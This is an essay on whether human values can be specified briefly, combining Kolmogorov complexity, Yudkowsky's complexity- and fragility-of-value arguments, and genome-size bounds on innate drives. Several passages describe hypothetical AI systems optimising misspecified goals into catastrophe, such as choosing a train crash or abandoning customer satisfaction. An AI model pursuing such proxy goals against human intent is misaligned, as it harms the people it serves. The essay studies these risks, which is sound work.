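# Short descriptions of human values and the difficulty of specifying them

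## Description length, generators and values

Human values are what people care about, such as staying alive, the company of friends, fair treatment, music, and keeping a promise to somebody who has died. Specifying them means producing a text, program or procedure that determines what people would count as better or worse in situations nobody has listed in advance. This is hard, as people who have tried to draft laws know. Some writers go further and defend the complexity-of-value thesis, which says that no short, direct statement of a goal captures what humans value.

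One objection from biology is that human values might be easy to specify, because a few innate drives and learning rules produce them. Newborns have no views on privacy or burial. They have drives such as hunger, fear and attachment to the people who feed them, and a brain that changes with experience according to some set of learning rules. Everything an adult cares about develops from that start.

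Answering yes to that question takes two steps. The first is to infer that values have a short description if a small generator (a program or process that produces values when it runs) can produce them. This is close to a theorem, as long as the description's length includes all the input the generator needs. The second step, inferring that values with a short description are easy to specify, is a good deal weaker. Both steps depend on what "short" means, which mathematics defines exactly.

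### Kolmogorov complexity

Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived independently, in the 1960s, at the standard measure of description length. Write the object as a string of bits, x. Fix a universal computer U, meaning one that can run any program given enough memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes U print x and then stop:

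K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) discuss three strings in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that show how the measure behaves. A run of ten thousand 1s has very low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. Only the loop's counter grows with the string, and the number 10,000 takes 14 bits. The digits of pi look random, but a fixed program can compute any number of them, so describing the first billion bits of pi takes that program plus about 30 bits to specify the length. A record of fair coin flips almost always has no program much shorter than one that quotes it in full. If the coin is biased and lands heads nine times in ten, the record can be compressed to a little under half a bit per flip.

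Pi is an encouraging example for people who think human values are simple, because a very short program can generate its endless and apparently patternless digits.

Values are not literally a string of bits, so some encoding has to come first. A natural choice is a function that takes descriptions of two situations and returns the better one. For functions, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, define K(f) as the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. A table of all the answers would fill more paper than there is, and that tells us nothing about K(f), since a short program might compute the whole table. (Real people contradict themselves and change their minds, so treating their values as one tidy function is already an idealisation.)

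The definition places no limit on running time, so a program that takes a trillion years to run counts as a description just as much as one that takes a second. Other measures, such as Charles Bennett's logical depth, take running time into account.

### Most things have no short description

Few strings have short descriptions. There are 2^n strings of n bits. Programs are bit strings, and fewer than 2^(n−c) bit strings are shorter than n−c bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one n-bit string in 2^c can be shortened by more than c bits. That is fewer than one in a thousand for c = 10, and fewer than one in a million for c = 20.

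Shen (2015) makes the same point with a puzzle in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*. A company claims that its software compresses every sufficiently long file to at most 90% of its size. The claim must be false because there are not enough short files. At least two originals would have to share a compressed version, and no decompressor could tell which one to restore.

We cannot assume that human values have a short description, because an arbitrary ranking of situations would almost certainly lack one. If human values do have a short description, there should be a reason, and a small generator would be a sufficient one. The objection from biology therefore has force as a claim about K.

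### The choice of computer, and why K has no calculator

K seems to depend on the computer, or equivalently on the programming language. It does, but only up to a constant. Suppose the shortest Java program for x has a certain length. Somebody who prefers LISP can write a Java compiler in LISP, put it in front of the Java program, and get a LISP program that prints x. The extra cost is the length of the compiler, which is the same for every x. The argument works in the other direction too, so for any two universal languages there is a constant C with

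|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every x.

This result, the invariance theorem, lets people speak of *the* complexity of an object, but it is weaker than it sounds. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice, which matters most for short strings. For example, one can build a universal computer that prints the whole of human values when given the single bit 1 and runs every program that starts with 0 normally. Human values have a complexity of one bit on that machine because the designer put the description in the hardware. Grünwald and Vitányi accordingly regard a bare statement of the form "K(a) = b" as not very meaningful. Any estimate of the number of bits in human values needs to specify an ordinary, fixed language in which to count them.

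Even with the language fixed, no program can compute K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and print the first whose complexity is at least m. That program would consist of the K-calculator, a few lines of loop and the number m. Only m varies, and the number of bits needed to write it grows with its logarithm. For a large enough m, the whole program would therefore be shorter than m bits, yet it would print a string that no program under m bits can print. Shen notes that this is a formal version of the Berry paradox, in which *the smallest number that no English phrase of twelve words can define* is itself an English phrase of twelve words and seems to define that number.

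The length of any program that prints x and stops is an upper bound on K(x). Running more programs for longer improves the bound, which eventually reaches K(x), but the search is too slow to be practical, and there is in general no way to tell when the bound has reached K(x). In practice, people compress x with a program such as gzip and use the size of the result as an estimate. This works for many kinds of data but fails badly for others, such as the binary digits of pi, on which gzip saves essentially nothing.

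Lower bounds on complexity are even harder to prove. Chaitin showed that a sound formal theory can prove statements of the form "the complexity of x exceeds n" only for n below some constant, which Shen puts very roughly at no more than 100,000 bits for natural choices of theory and language. The string produced by a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity far above that, but standard mathematics cannot prove this for that particular string.

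I think this asymmetry deserves more attention than it gets in arguments about values.

 

If human values are simple, someone could in principle prove it by producing a short program that specifies them. No one can prove that their complexity exceeds a modest threshold, so people who believe values are complex have to argue from evidence, such as the short statements of values that have been tried and found inadequate.

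### Descriptions that lean on something else

Most real descriptions assume a reader who already knows a lot. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Shen illustrates this with the example of sending a string x to a friend in as few bits as possible. If the friend already has a similar string y, the message can be much shorter. K(x|y) doesn't count the information in y, but a description of both strings must include it. Up to small logarithmic terms, the complexity of the pair x and y equals K(y) + K(x|y).

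The video game .kkrieger is a small file that generates a much larger amount of data. A subdivision of the German group Farbrausch wrote it for a 2004 competition in which the whole game had to fit into 96 kilobytes. It is a playable three-dimensional shooter with several weapons and kinds of enemy, and its executable takes up 97,280 bytes, according to *Procedural Planetary Multi-resolution Terrain Generation for Games* (2018). The file stores steps for making pictures of walls, rather than the finished pictures: starting from a simple pattern, adding noise, blurring it and distorting it. Models of objects begin as cubes and cylinders, which other routines reshape. According to Activision Blizzard's *A brief history of the world’s smallest first-person shooter*, the computer carries out these steps when the game starts, and the result occupies about 300 megabytes of memory, about three thousand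 times the size of the file.

So .kkrieger has a short description, but nobody knows how short it could be. The developers had a 120-kilobyte version, then removed redundant code and used their own compressor to reach 96. The size of each version was an upper bound on K, and a cleverer team might have gone lower. The game also relies on Windows libraries and fonts, and uses Microsoft's DirectX software for lighting, so 97,280 bytes is an upper bound on its conditional complexity, given a Windows computer. On a bare machine, the developers would have had to supply all of that as well.

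The game's small file size also did not make it easy to run or quick to make. Tammo Hinrichs, who worked on the game, conceded in the forum post *96KB game that will make your computer beg for mercy* that it had "insane hardware and memory requirements" and many bugs. It took about two years of part-time work and lasts about ten minutes.

### Innate machinery, adult values and a written specification

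The word "values" can refer to several things in this argument, and it helps to give them letters. Let g be the innate machinery, meaning the drives and learning rules. Let v be adult values, what a grown person cares about. Between them lies e, everything that happens to the person on the way: parents, language, illness, school, luck. If a program of length c can carry out development, turning g and e into v, then

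K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e|g) + c.

This is the near-theorem behind the objection from biology. Simple machinery limits the complexity of values, but the bound also includes the complexity of experience and of the process of development, while the objection includes only K(g). The same innate machinery, or something very close to it, produced both Spartans and Quakers, so g alone does not identify which adult values are in question. The inequality does not settle how much e adds. Much of what happens to a child may have no effect on v, in which case v has a shorter description than one that includes the full biography.

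The third object is a written specification, s, which somebody gives to a reader or a machine to specify v. It could be a list of principles, a copy of g with instructions for running it, or a reference to people who already have the values. It cannot be much shorter than K(v|r), where r is what the recipient already knows and can do, but it can easily be much longer. Most people possess v without being able to write any s.

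### What a usable specification has to do

A specification that people could use has to meet five demands:

1. It must be short enough to write down.
2. Somebody must be able to find it with the knowledge and time available.
3. Running it must cost no more computing power and time than its users can afford.
4. It must be readable as values, so that whoever holds it can tell what it ranks above what.
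5. The system that receives it must act on it, since a swindler can know exactly what a victim cares about and be no kinder for it.

A small K is relevant to the demand for shortness, but it means only that some short program exists. An experiment by Shaw and colleagues shows that such a program can be hard to find even when it exists. They used a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and a very simple task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or an even number of 1s. They first constructed by hand, with the help of a compiler, a set of weights that solves the task and has a description length of about 870 bits under their measure. Then they trained the same kind of network from random starting weights, with an objective that explicitly rewards short descriptions. The trained network's description length was about 2.8 million bits. It got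 every training example right but only 60% of the out-of-distribution test cases, which used strings of other lengths, while the hand-built network got all of those cases right. The short solution existed and scored better on the objective, but the standard optimisation method did not reach it. The experiment covers one toy task and one family of optimisers, so the size of the gap means little for values. However, the researchers already knew the answer to their task, which nobody does for values.

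Short programs can also be hard to understand. Ken Perlin, whose noise function .kkrieger uses for its textures, has written about an animated bubble that takes only a few dozen lines of code, plus a few dozen more for his standard functions. He observes that other people find such code hard to understand because it is so compact, and he suggests "unpacking" such programs so that readers can see how they work. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation that humans can interpret. It is necessary because people can read and remember only so much. They consider an apparent counterexample, a text that repeats "01" a million times, which is long but clear because the reader can grasp a very short equivalent, a loop that prints "01" a million times. With a program that specifies drives and learning rules,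 the reader may understand every line and still have no idea, without running it, what the resulting adult would think about privacy.

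## What the complexity-of-value thesis claims

The best-known argument that human values need a long description is a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An old woman is inside a burning building, and her child, who uses a wheelchair, cannot get to her. The child has an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time until a chosen outcome occurs. The Pump doesn't understand English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. The child shows it a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, gets it to pick out the rest of her body, and sets it to favour futures in which that body is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the air, away from the centre of the building at high speed. This outcome scores very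 well by the measure the child entered.

If the child had ruled out explosions, the mother might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Ruling out falls would leave other disasters, and the outcomes short of disaster need ranking too. The child would rather have her unhurt than burned, would rather a firefighter fetched her than a giant purple monster, and would accept the death of the family dog but not that of a neighbour. Yudkowsky grants that a message of finite length could describe all the judgements a person would make. "But just because this complexity is finite does not make it small," he writes, and he concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality. (He added a note in 2024 that the post is about what an AI would have to want, and not about what it could predict.)

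A firefighter would need only the seven words that the child shouts, "Get my mother out of that building!", because the firefighter already cares whether the mother is hurt. The conditional complexity of the values v given the recipient r, written K(v|r), is small when r is another human being. The story is about how much larger it gets when r is a machine that knows nothing about people.

The growing list of exceptions is weaker evidence for the thesis than it looks. Yudkowsky compares it to teaching a machine arithmetic by entering one fact after another, such as 15 + 15 = 30 and 15 + 16 = 31. That list never ends because its author doesn't know the rule for addition, which takes only a few lines of code. Similarly, someone listing bad ways to leave a burning building would keep finding more even if values had a short description that nobody had found yet.

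### From "high Kolmogorov complexity" to a truth condition

LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, has an early wiki entry called *Complexity of value*. It defines the term as the thesis that human values have "high Kolmogorov complexity", and adds that a few simple rules cannot sum them up. The Alignment Forum's *complexity of value* page still had the same wording in December 2024.

The two halves of this definition are not equivalent. A program of 50 kilobytes is far too long to count as a few simple rules, but it is only about half the size of .kkrieger. Whether 50 kilobytes is "high" depends on what one expected, because the definition gives no threshold. Other writers, such as Muehlhauser and Helm in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue for the single conclusion that human values are "complex and difficult to specify", as if complexity implied difficulty.

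Yudkowsky states the thesis most carefully in *Complexity of value*, an entry for the website Arbital that he and other editors last updated in April 2016. The entry claims that if an AI had to do the right things "without further looking at humans", so that its programmers had to put in everything it needed before they finished, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. A shorter version is that there is "no simple and non-meta solution", where a meta solution gets an AI to learn what people want instead of telling it.

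The entry assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI can have almost any goal, however intelligent it is. If intelligent AIs came to share human values on their own, nobody would need to write them down. Given orthogonality, Yudkowsky derives the complexity of value from three narrower propositions.

The first claim, intrinsic complexity, is that values contain many independent facts that no single simple rule generates. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a person trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction a human in a perfect simulation. The person then has to explain that friends should be real. Each correction adds something the AI could not have worked out from the earlier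 ones. Yudkowsky thinks that writing the whole definition by hand would be at least as hard as writing a rule by hand that recognises pictures of cats, which he takes to be impossible.

The cat comparison is useful because computers do recognise cats. Programmers run a fairly short training program on a large set of labelled photographs, and the resulting recogniser contains many numbers that nobody wrote. Its description length is at most that of the training program plus the photographs. This has the same form as the bound on values from innate machinery and experience, K(g) + K(e|g) + c. The rule behind the facts about worthwhile happiness could therefore be short even if nobody could write out the facts themselves. How independent those facts are depends on how many bits experience supplies.

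The second proposition, incompressibility, is that attempts to reduce values to an elegant principle fail, and that no simple instruction happens to lead an AI to good outcomes either. Yudkowsky's examples of failed reductions are Jeremy Bentham's attempt to reduce values to pleasure and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce them to progress in compressing what one perceives. The third proposition is the fragility of value. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness took 1000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example because the missing 50 required that somebody be conscious.

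The entry also says that complexity of value is true if, among "viable and acceptable real-world methodologies" for building AI, there is no reliably knowable way to give the AI object-level preferences of low algorithmic complexity and get enough of the possible value by running it. Object-level preferences are preferences about the world itself, as opposed to instructions to find out what people want. Earlier summaries in LessWrong's revision history already had this restriction.

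This thesis is a good deal narrower than the claim that K(values) is large. It would still be true if a very short program specified human values exactly, making K(values) small, but nobody could find the program or recognise it as correct. The same holds if the program were impractical or unethical to run, and Yudkowsky himself sets aside a hypothetical small machine that reruns evolution until something like humanity appears. The thesis would be false, however, if K(values) were enormous but some simple goal still brought about enough of what people value.

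Yudkowsky measures simplicity against short descriptions: a page of Python, a five-line specification or an imaginary definition of 1000 bytes. A biologist who considers a megabyte a small program may therefore not disagree with a philosopher who thinks no page of code could capture friendship.

A commenter on Arbital's *Complexity of value* also questions how much complexity matters. The commenter argues that even if all humans were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one formula for it. The reply is that the degree of difficulty matters for smaller jobs, since people may want an AI to paint all the cars pink without also tiling the galaxies with pink cars. Both accept that a goal that is simple to state can still be hard to specify safely.

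### Frankena's list

Defenders of the thesis usually begin with the philosopher William Frankena's 1973 list of intrinsic goods, meaning things that are good for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls it one of the most comprehensive lists of its kind. The list has eighteen groups of entries, starting with life, consciousness and activity and ending with good reputation. The others include pleasure, truth, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, power and adventure.

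The number of entries is weak evidence that human values are complex, since the whole list is only a bit over 600 characters long. It is that short because it doesn't define terms like "friendship" and readers have to supply the meaning. Yudkowsky therefore relies on the claims that the items do not reduce to one another and that the terms in them probably have no short definitions.

His argument about reduction is good within its limits. It aims to show that people don't want freedom only because it makes them happy. A weak agent that cared only about happiness might give people a little more freedom, since that would often make them happier. A powerful one would look for better methods and end up with a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, none of them free. People who dislike that outcome must care about freedom for its own sake.

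Yudkowsky's argument about happiness establishes that freedom and happiness are separate ends, but separate ends can have a common source. In the game .kkrieger, for example, a few routines draw all the walls, though no wall is a means to another. To show that Frankena's items contain independent information, Yudkowsky would have to show that knowing how a creature came to want some of them would not help to predict the rest, which he does not attempt in this argument.

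The point about definitions is stronger. Philosophers have been trying to define knowledge and justice since Plato, and nobody has produced a definition that a programmer could write as code. Their failure is fairly strong evidence that no short explicit definition exists, but it is very little evidence against a short program that would grow into a creature able to tell justice from injustice, because philosophers were not looking for one.

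### The argument from evolution

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, another post from 2007, Yudkowsky offers a reason why human values are so varied. Natural selection favours genes by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves, including the copies in its relatives. In principle, a creature could care about nothing but fitness. It would eat because it knew that food would help it reproduce, and it would have no use for contraception.

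Evolution didn't produce that creature, because early brains could not represent fitness or foresee that eating fat in autumn leads to children in summer. They could respond to things close at hand that tended to go with fitness. Genes that made fat taste good spread, as did genes for liking sex, helping siblings and scaring off competitors. When animals later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already liked. Evolution cannot redesign a brain from scratch, so the old rewards stayed, and people now pursue them whether or not they lead to offspring. Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire".

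This is a convincing explanation of why "maximise your fitness" is not a description of human values. It also removes one reason to expect some other single principle to fit. But it doesn't give a lower bound on the length of a description of human values. The thousand is a figure of speech, but if we take it literally and allow 1000 bits for each shard, the total is a million bits, or 125 kilobytes, which is in the same range as a game that fits in 96 kilobytes.

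The argument is also mostly about g, the innate machinery, and only indirectly about v, the adult values. In Yudkowsky's own account, the genes provide a reward for fatty food, and the animal has to learn which prey tastes best. The objection from biology describes the same arrangement, with a fairly small set of rewards and a great deal of learning. The godshatter story gives us reason to expect more than one drive, but it doesn't settle whether the list of drives is long or short compared with everything that adults come to care about.

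### Most strings do not compress

Yudkowsky makes one argument that is meant to count against every simple principle, including those nobody has thought of yet. He points out that most 1000-byte strings do not compress, and that fewer than 1 in 1024 could shrink to 990 bytes.

Under the counting theorem in Shen, Yudkowsky's figure of 1 in 1024 is the limit for strings that lose more than ten bits. Ten bytes are 80 bits, so roughly one string in 2^80, or about 1.2 × 10^24, can be compressed from 1000 bytes to 990. For a reduction to 10 bytes, which the entry also mentions, the proportion is about one in 10^2384. Yudkowsky's statement is still true, since he wrote "fewer than", and correcting the figure makes his argument look much stronger.

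It doesn't make the argument better, though, because the problem is in the other premise. The theorem is about strings picked at random from all strings of a given length, and human values weren't picked that way. Almost no string of a million characters can be shortened by half, but an ordinary compression program can do this to most novels, because English prose is a very unusual kind of string. The digits of pi are unusual too, because they have a short generator. Human values would also be unusual if they had one, and whether they do is the question at issue. Assuming that values resemble a typical string therefore means assuming that they have no short generator.

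The remaining point is about the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that all human values reduce to one principle needs a specific reason to think so, and elegance is not the right kind of reason. A small generator of those values would be a good reason, but only biology can show whether one exists.

### Values after reflection

The discussion so far has been about what people care about now. The early LessWrong entry concedes that perhaps not all of our values matter morally, and that those that do might form a tractable subset. In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular LessWrong contributor, developed this into an objection. Suppose a person's real values are those the person would endorse after long reflection. People's initial wants are certainly a jumble, and evolution explains why, but many of them might be mere behaviour that people would discard. When a commenter asked whether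 he would discard boredom, Dai thought it plausible. He felt it as an emotion but saw no clear reason to turn it into a preference about how the universe should go. People who start with a strong intuition that morality is simple might arrive at simple values through reflection, and Dai saw no proof that they would be making a mistake.

One reply was that simplicity is improbable. Brains are full of accidental complications, and expecting all this detail to add up to a simple summary is like expecting the air in a room to gather in one corner. Dai answered that some of the detail is irrelevant. Someone with Tourette's syndrome, for example, may swear involuntarily without valuing swearing. If some of the complexity drops out on reflection, the claim that most of it stays needs its own argument. Dai's answer seems right, and the reply repeats the counting argument, with the same gap.

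A second reply examined theories that people who want simple values tend to favour, such as utilitarianism, the view that one should bring about as much welfare as possible. Utilitarians still have to decide whether to maximise total or average welfare, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, and how to compare infinite worlds. They also have to decide what physically counts as pleasure, including whether a computer program can become ten times more valuable by storing a bigger number in a register. After sixty years of work, no utilitarian had a theory precise enough to program. Dai responded that until recently hardly any of them had a motive to write one, and that if every value system is complex in this way, human values need not be more complex than those of a machine that maximises pleasure.

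The choices within utilitarianism add less to K than they seem to. Once somebody has defined welfare exactly, choosing between total and average takes one bit, and a dozen such choices take about a dozen bits. Most of the length would be in the definition of pleasure, and nobody knows how long that is. So the reply does little to show that reflective values have high complexity. It does support the truth condition in the Arbital entry, which is whether there is a simple specification that somebody could *reliably know* to be right.

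A commenter on an earlier post by Dai, *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), observes that complex values fit naturally with moral anti-realism, because values that depend on the peculiarities of human beings can inherit their complexity. Simple values fit with moral realism, the view that moral truths hold independently of what anyone thinks. The commenter cites a survey in which 56.3% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% towards anti-realism, and thinks forum members were far too sure of themselves. Another participant found that realism had a narrower lead among specialists in metaethics, 42.5% to 38.2%. However, even a simple moral truth would not make v simple unless people came to care about that truth instead of what they care about now.

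### Complex values and simple outcomes

The 2010 post itself makes a different point, that complex values can lead to a simple outcome. Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human being and one more, a wish to fill the universe with matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. The alien's values are as complex as anyone's, but he cares about this wish far more than about anything else. While he cannot carry it out, he goes to work, loves his family and seems quite normal. If he hands his values to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes very simple.

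Something similar might be true of humans. A person can use only so many meals and friends, so most human values may be easy to satisfy for someone with the resources of a galaxy. A few may have no such limit. If so, those few would shape nearly all of a far future that was good by human standards, and an AI that had only those values might get people almost everything they want. Dai thought programmers could perhaps write those values into an AI by hand.

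Dai attached the condition that the values must add together, so that leaving one out loses only that value's contribution. But values may interact, for example by multiplying. If the worth of an experience is its pleasantness times its novelty, an AI that optimizes only for pleasantness can reduce novelty to zero and make the experience worthless. His shortcut then fails unless the programmers also include the interacting values, even those that do not themselves scale with resources.

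### Length and fragility

In Yudkowsky's examples in *Value is Fragile* (2009), values multiply, so the lack of one can make the whole outcome nearly worthless. He describes a mind that has every human value except the dislike of repetition, so it replays one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind cares about the feeling of discovery but not about discovering anything. A third makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. He claims that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, but not that this is true of every value. The older LessWrong entry compares this to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right does not connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend.

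A specification of values can be long without being fragile, even though a longer one has more to get wrong. Suppose that what people value is the sum of a thousand separate goods, each contributing between 0 and 0.001, and that a machine maximises a specification that omits fifty of them but gets the rest right. The omission lowers the score of the best state of the world by at most 0.05, and the machine will choose a state that scores at least as high as this reduced score, so people end up within 0.05 of the best they could have had. This holds however hard the machine optimises and however many pages it takes to describe each good.

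A short specification can also be fragile, and a tiny example is enough to show it. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine an AI in charge of a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Each train can go straight on or turn, which makes four possible states. Humans like it best when both trains go straight. Turning one of them causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash. The AI agrees with the humans about three of the states and is wrong about one:

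| State | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn (crash) | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The full human specification here is four numbers, and if one is wrong, an AI that maximises its own score chooses the crash.

The example illustrates a theorem. Let X be a finite set of states, and let f and g be the human's and the AI's value functions, which assign each state a number from 0 to 1. Training guarantees only that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if, as the AI's power to optimise grows without limit, the expected human value falls to the lowest value any state has. If f is not constant and humans regard no state as perfect (no state gets a 1), then a catastrophic g can pass the test exactly when

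β ≥ 1/|X|.

To get g, the proof raises f's value for the state humans like least to 1 and leaves the other values unchanged. The two functions then disagree on only one state out of |X|, but no other state has a value of 1, so a strong enough optimiser of g ends up in the worst state. If β is smaller than 1/|X|, the test allows no disagreement and g must equal f. This threshold is a quarter with two switches, but twenty switches have 2^20 configurations, so the error rate would have to be below one in a million.

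The error threshold for catastrophe is higher when humans give some states a perfect 1 and f takes at least three different values. A catastrophic g must then give every perfect state a lower value than f does and a terrible state a higher one, so the threshold becomes (m + 1)/|X|, where m is the number of perfect states. If people would be fully content with one state in ten, an AI could be wrong about nearly 10% of states without any risk of the total catastrophe in the definition. The threshold therefore depends on how particular people are about which state they end up in, not on how many bits it takes to write f down.

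The harm also depends on how strongly the AI optimises. One of the paper's optimisers multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k·g(x)), where k is the AI's power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In this model, a weak AI with the wrong values does hardly any harm. At the junction, with the four states equally likely at first, expected human value is 0.50 when k is 0, about 0.49 when k is 1, 0.26 when k is 10 and less than 0.01 when k is 50.

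Giving values the wrong weights can also do this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) when leaving some of the things people care about out of an AI's goal can do arbitrarily large harm. Cross and colleagues look at an AI that cares about all the right things but weighs them differently than people do. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager values both serving more meals and having satisfied customers. With the wrong exchange rate between the two, it buys the cheapest ingredients and gives up on satisfaction completely. How bad the outcome can get depends on which combinations are physically possible, and for some sets of possibilities no such AI does badly.

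These theorems show that catastrophic value functions exist. Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown such functions to be likely, and they expect that under a strict test the most natural value functions would suit people well. Calculating a probability would require knowing which functions training tends to produce. The researchers mention evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and add that the probabilities would then depend heavily on the choice of universal computer.

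Even if f were short, such a bias would protect us less than one might think. However long a program for f is, a few extra lines can make it search all the states for the one with the lowest value and return 1 for that state. If no state is perfect, the new function is catastrophic because it ranks the worst state highest. Real training may never produce anything close to such a contrived function, but the shortness of f would not be the reason.

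## How short the innate part is

The easiest term to estimate in the bound K(v) ≤ K(g) + K(e|g) + c is K(g), the length of the shortest description of the innate drives and learning rules. Whatever people inherit through their DNA has to fit in the human genome, whose length biologists know.

### The genome as an upper bound

One set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, which can be stored in two bits, so the whole sequence takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. People carry two sets, one from each parent, but these are so alike that a program could store one set and a list of differences.

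Ordinary compression hardly lowers the figure. In *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge*, Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026) ran a range of compressors on the first 250 million symbols of a human genome. The best result was 1.847 bits per symbol. At that rate, the full genome would take about 716 megabytes.

However, data can have a short description that a compressor fails to find. Another file in the same contest held a pseudo-random sequence, which general-purpose compressors stored essentially unchanged. One team guessed that a standard random-number routine had produced it, and wrote a compressor that tries every starting number, or seed, from 0 to 65,535. The compressor found the right seed and stored the file in 14 bytes. The genome may also contain regularities that nobody has thought to look for.

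Larger reductions come from leaving out DNA that makes no difference to drives or learning, since a program for g doesn't have to reproduce anybody's chromosomes. Natural selection seems to maintain only about a tenth of the genome, or about 78 megabytes, while the rest drifts with no noticeable effect. Even the parts that code for proteins are partly redundant. Cells read them in groups of three bases, which take six bits to store, but the 64 possible groups stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, a choice that needs at most 4.4 bits.

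Much of what remains builds parts of the body other than the brain, such as the liver and bones. Nobody has a good figure for how much, partly because many genes are active in both the brain and the rest of the body. *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*, a LessWrong post that uses the genome as an upper bound, guesses that the bound could be one or two orders of magnitude too high. It cites junk DNA, genes that matter only to physiology, and features one could predict of any viable intelligent species. This would put the innate part between 8 and 78 megabytes. The lower figure is about eighty times the size of .kkrieger.

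The speed of evolution provides a rough check. In the 1960s the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that natural selection had added about 0.2 bits a year to our ancestors' genomes since the Cambrian period. Over 540 million years, that adds up to about 108 million bits, or 13.5 megabytes. This total covers every change to the body and brain since animals had at most very simple brains. The estimate is old and rests on a simple model of selection, so its agreement with the range above is only mildly reassuring.

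The bound covers only inherited DNA, not the cell that reads it, the womb or anything that happens after birth. The LessWrong post explicitly excludes history and social context. The bound also doesn't count the computation required. The post's thought experiment simulates people atom by atom on a huge quantum computer, then runs whole simulated societies to find out what their members value.

### Too small to list the wiring

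An adult brain has nearly 10^11 neurons and about 10^14 connections between them. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (De Domenico, 2025) calculates how much storage a wiring diagram would need. Using one bit to record whether each possible connection exists would take 10^22 bits. Listing only the existing connections, with 64-bit codes for the neurons, would take about 1.3 × 10^16 bits. The genome holds about 6 × 10^9 bits, so even the shorter diagram is some two million times too large for it.

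The exact power of ten depends on how the list of connections is written. Numbering 10^11 neurons takes only 37 bits each, and the shortest code for specifying 10^14 connections out of 10^22 possible ones needs about 2.8 × 10^15 bits. That is about 450,000 times the capacity of the genome, a little less than six orders of magnitude, and about 4.5 million times the capacity of the tenth of the genome that selection maintains. Recording the strength of each connection would increase both ratios.

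So genes contain rules for how neurons grow and connect, because they can't contain a list of the brain's connections. De Domenico adds that these rules don't fully determine the result, because chance and the environment also affect it. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the genome as specifying a developmental process, which then builds a brain that can learn. Engineers can copy this arrangement on a small scale. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), one network generates the weights of another.

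This is weaker evidence for simple values than it might seem, because it rules out only one way of inheriting them, as a finished circuit diagram. The number of bits doesn't show whether the 10^15 or so that don't come from the genome are trivia, such as which of two neighbouring neurons a fibre happened to reach, or include most of what a person has learned to care about.

### Values and the generators of values

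John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want), drew a distinction when a questioner in the discussion of his talk *the big picture of alignment talk part 1* asked whether an argument about the genome contradicted the complexity-of-value thesis. The argument was that, because the genome is small, whatever generates our values and cannot come from the environment is no more complex than tens or hundreds of fuzzy face detectors.

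Wentworth agrees that human values are not algorithmically simple, but argues that the *generators* of those values can be, because they take in a great deal of data from the world and turn it into values. If somebody worked out what the generators are, he argues, an AI given the sort of data people grow up with should in principle be able to reconstruct human values to within the ordinary variation between people raised in similar surroundings.

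In terms of the bound, K(g) can be small while K(v) is large, and K(e|g) accounts for the difference. The genome argument and the complexity-of-value thesis are then about different objects, so someone can consistently accept both. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, also favors simple generators and writes in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that human value formation is "not that complex".

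### What genes can refer to

Alex Turner, also an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that innate circuitry has to be fairly simple because genes cannot refer to the concepts a person will learn. He starts with the example of a developer who wants an AI to care about trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of trees during training, but nobody can write code before training that finds this concept among the network's millions of numbers, because nobody knows where or in what form it will appear.

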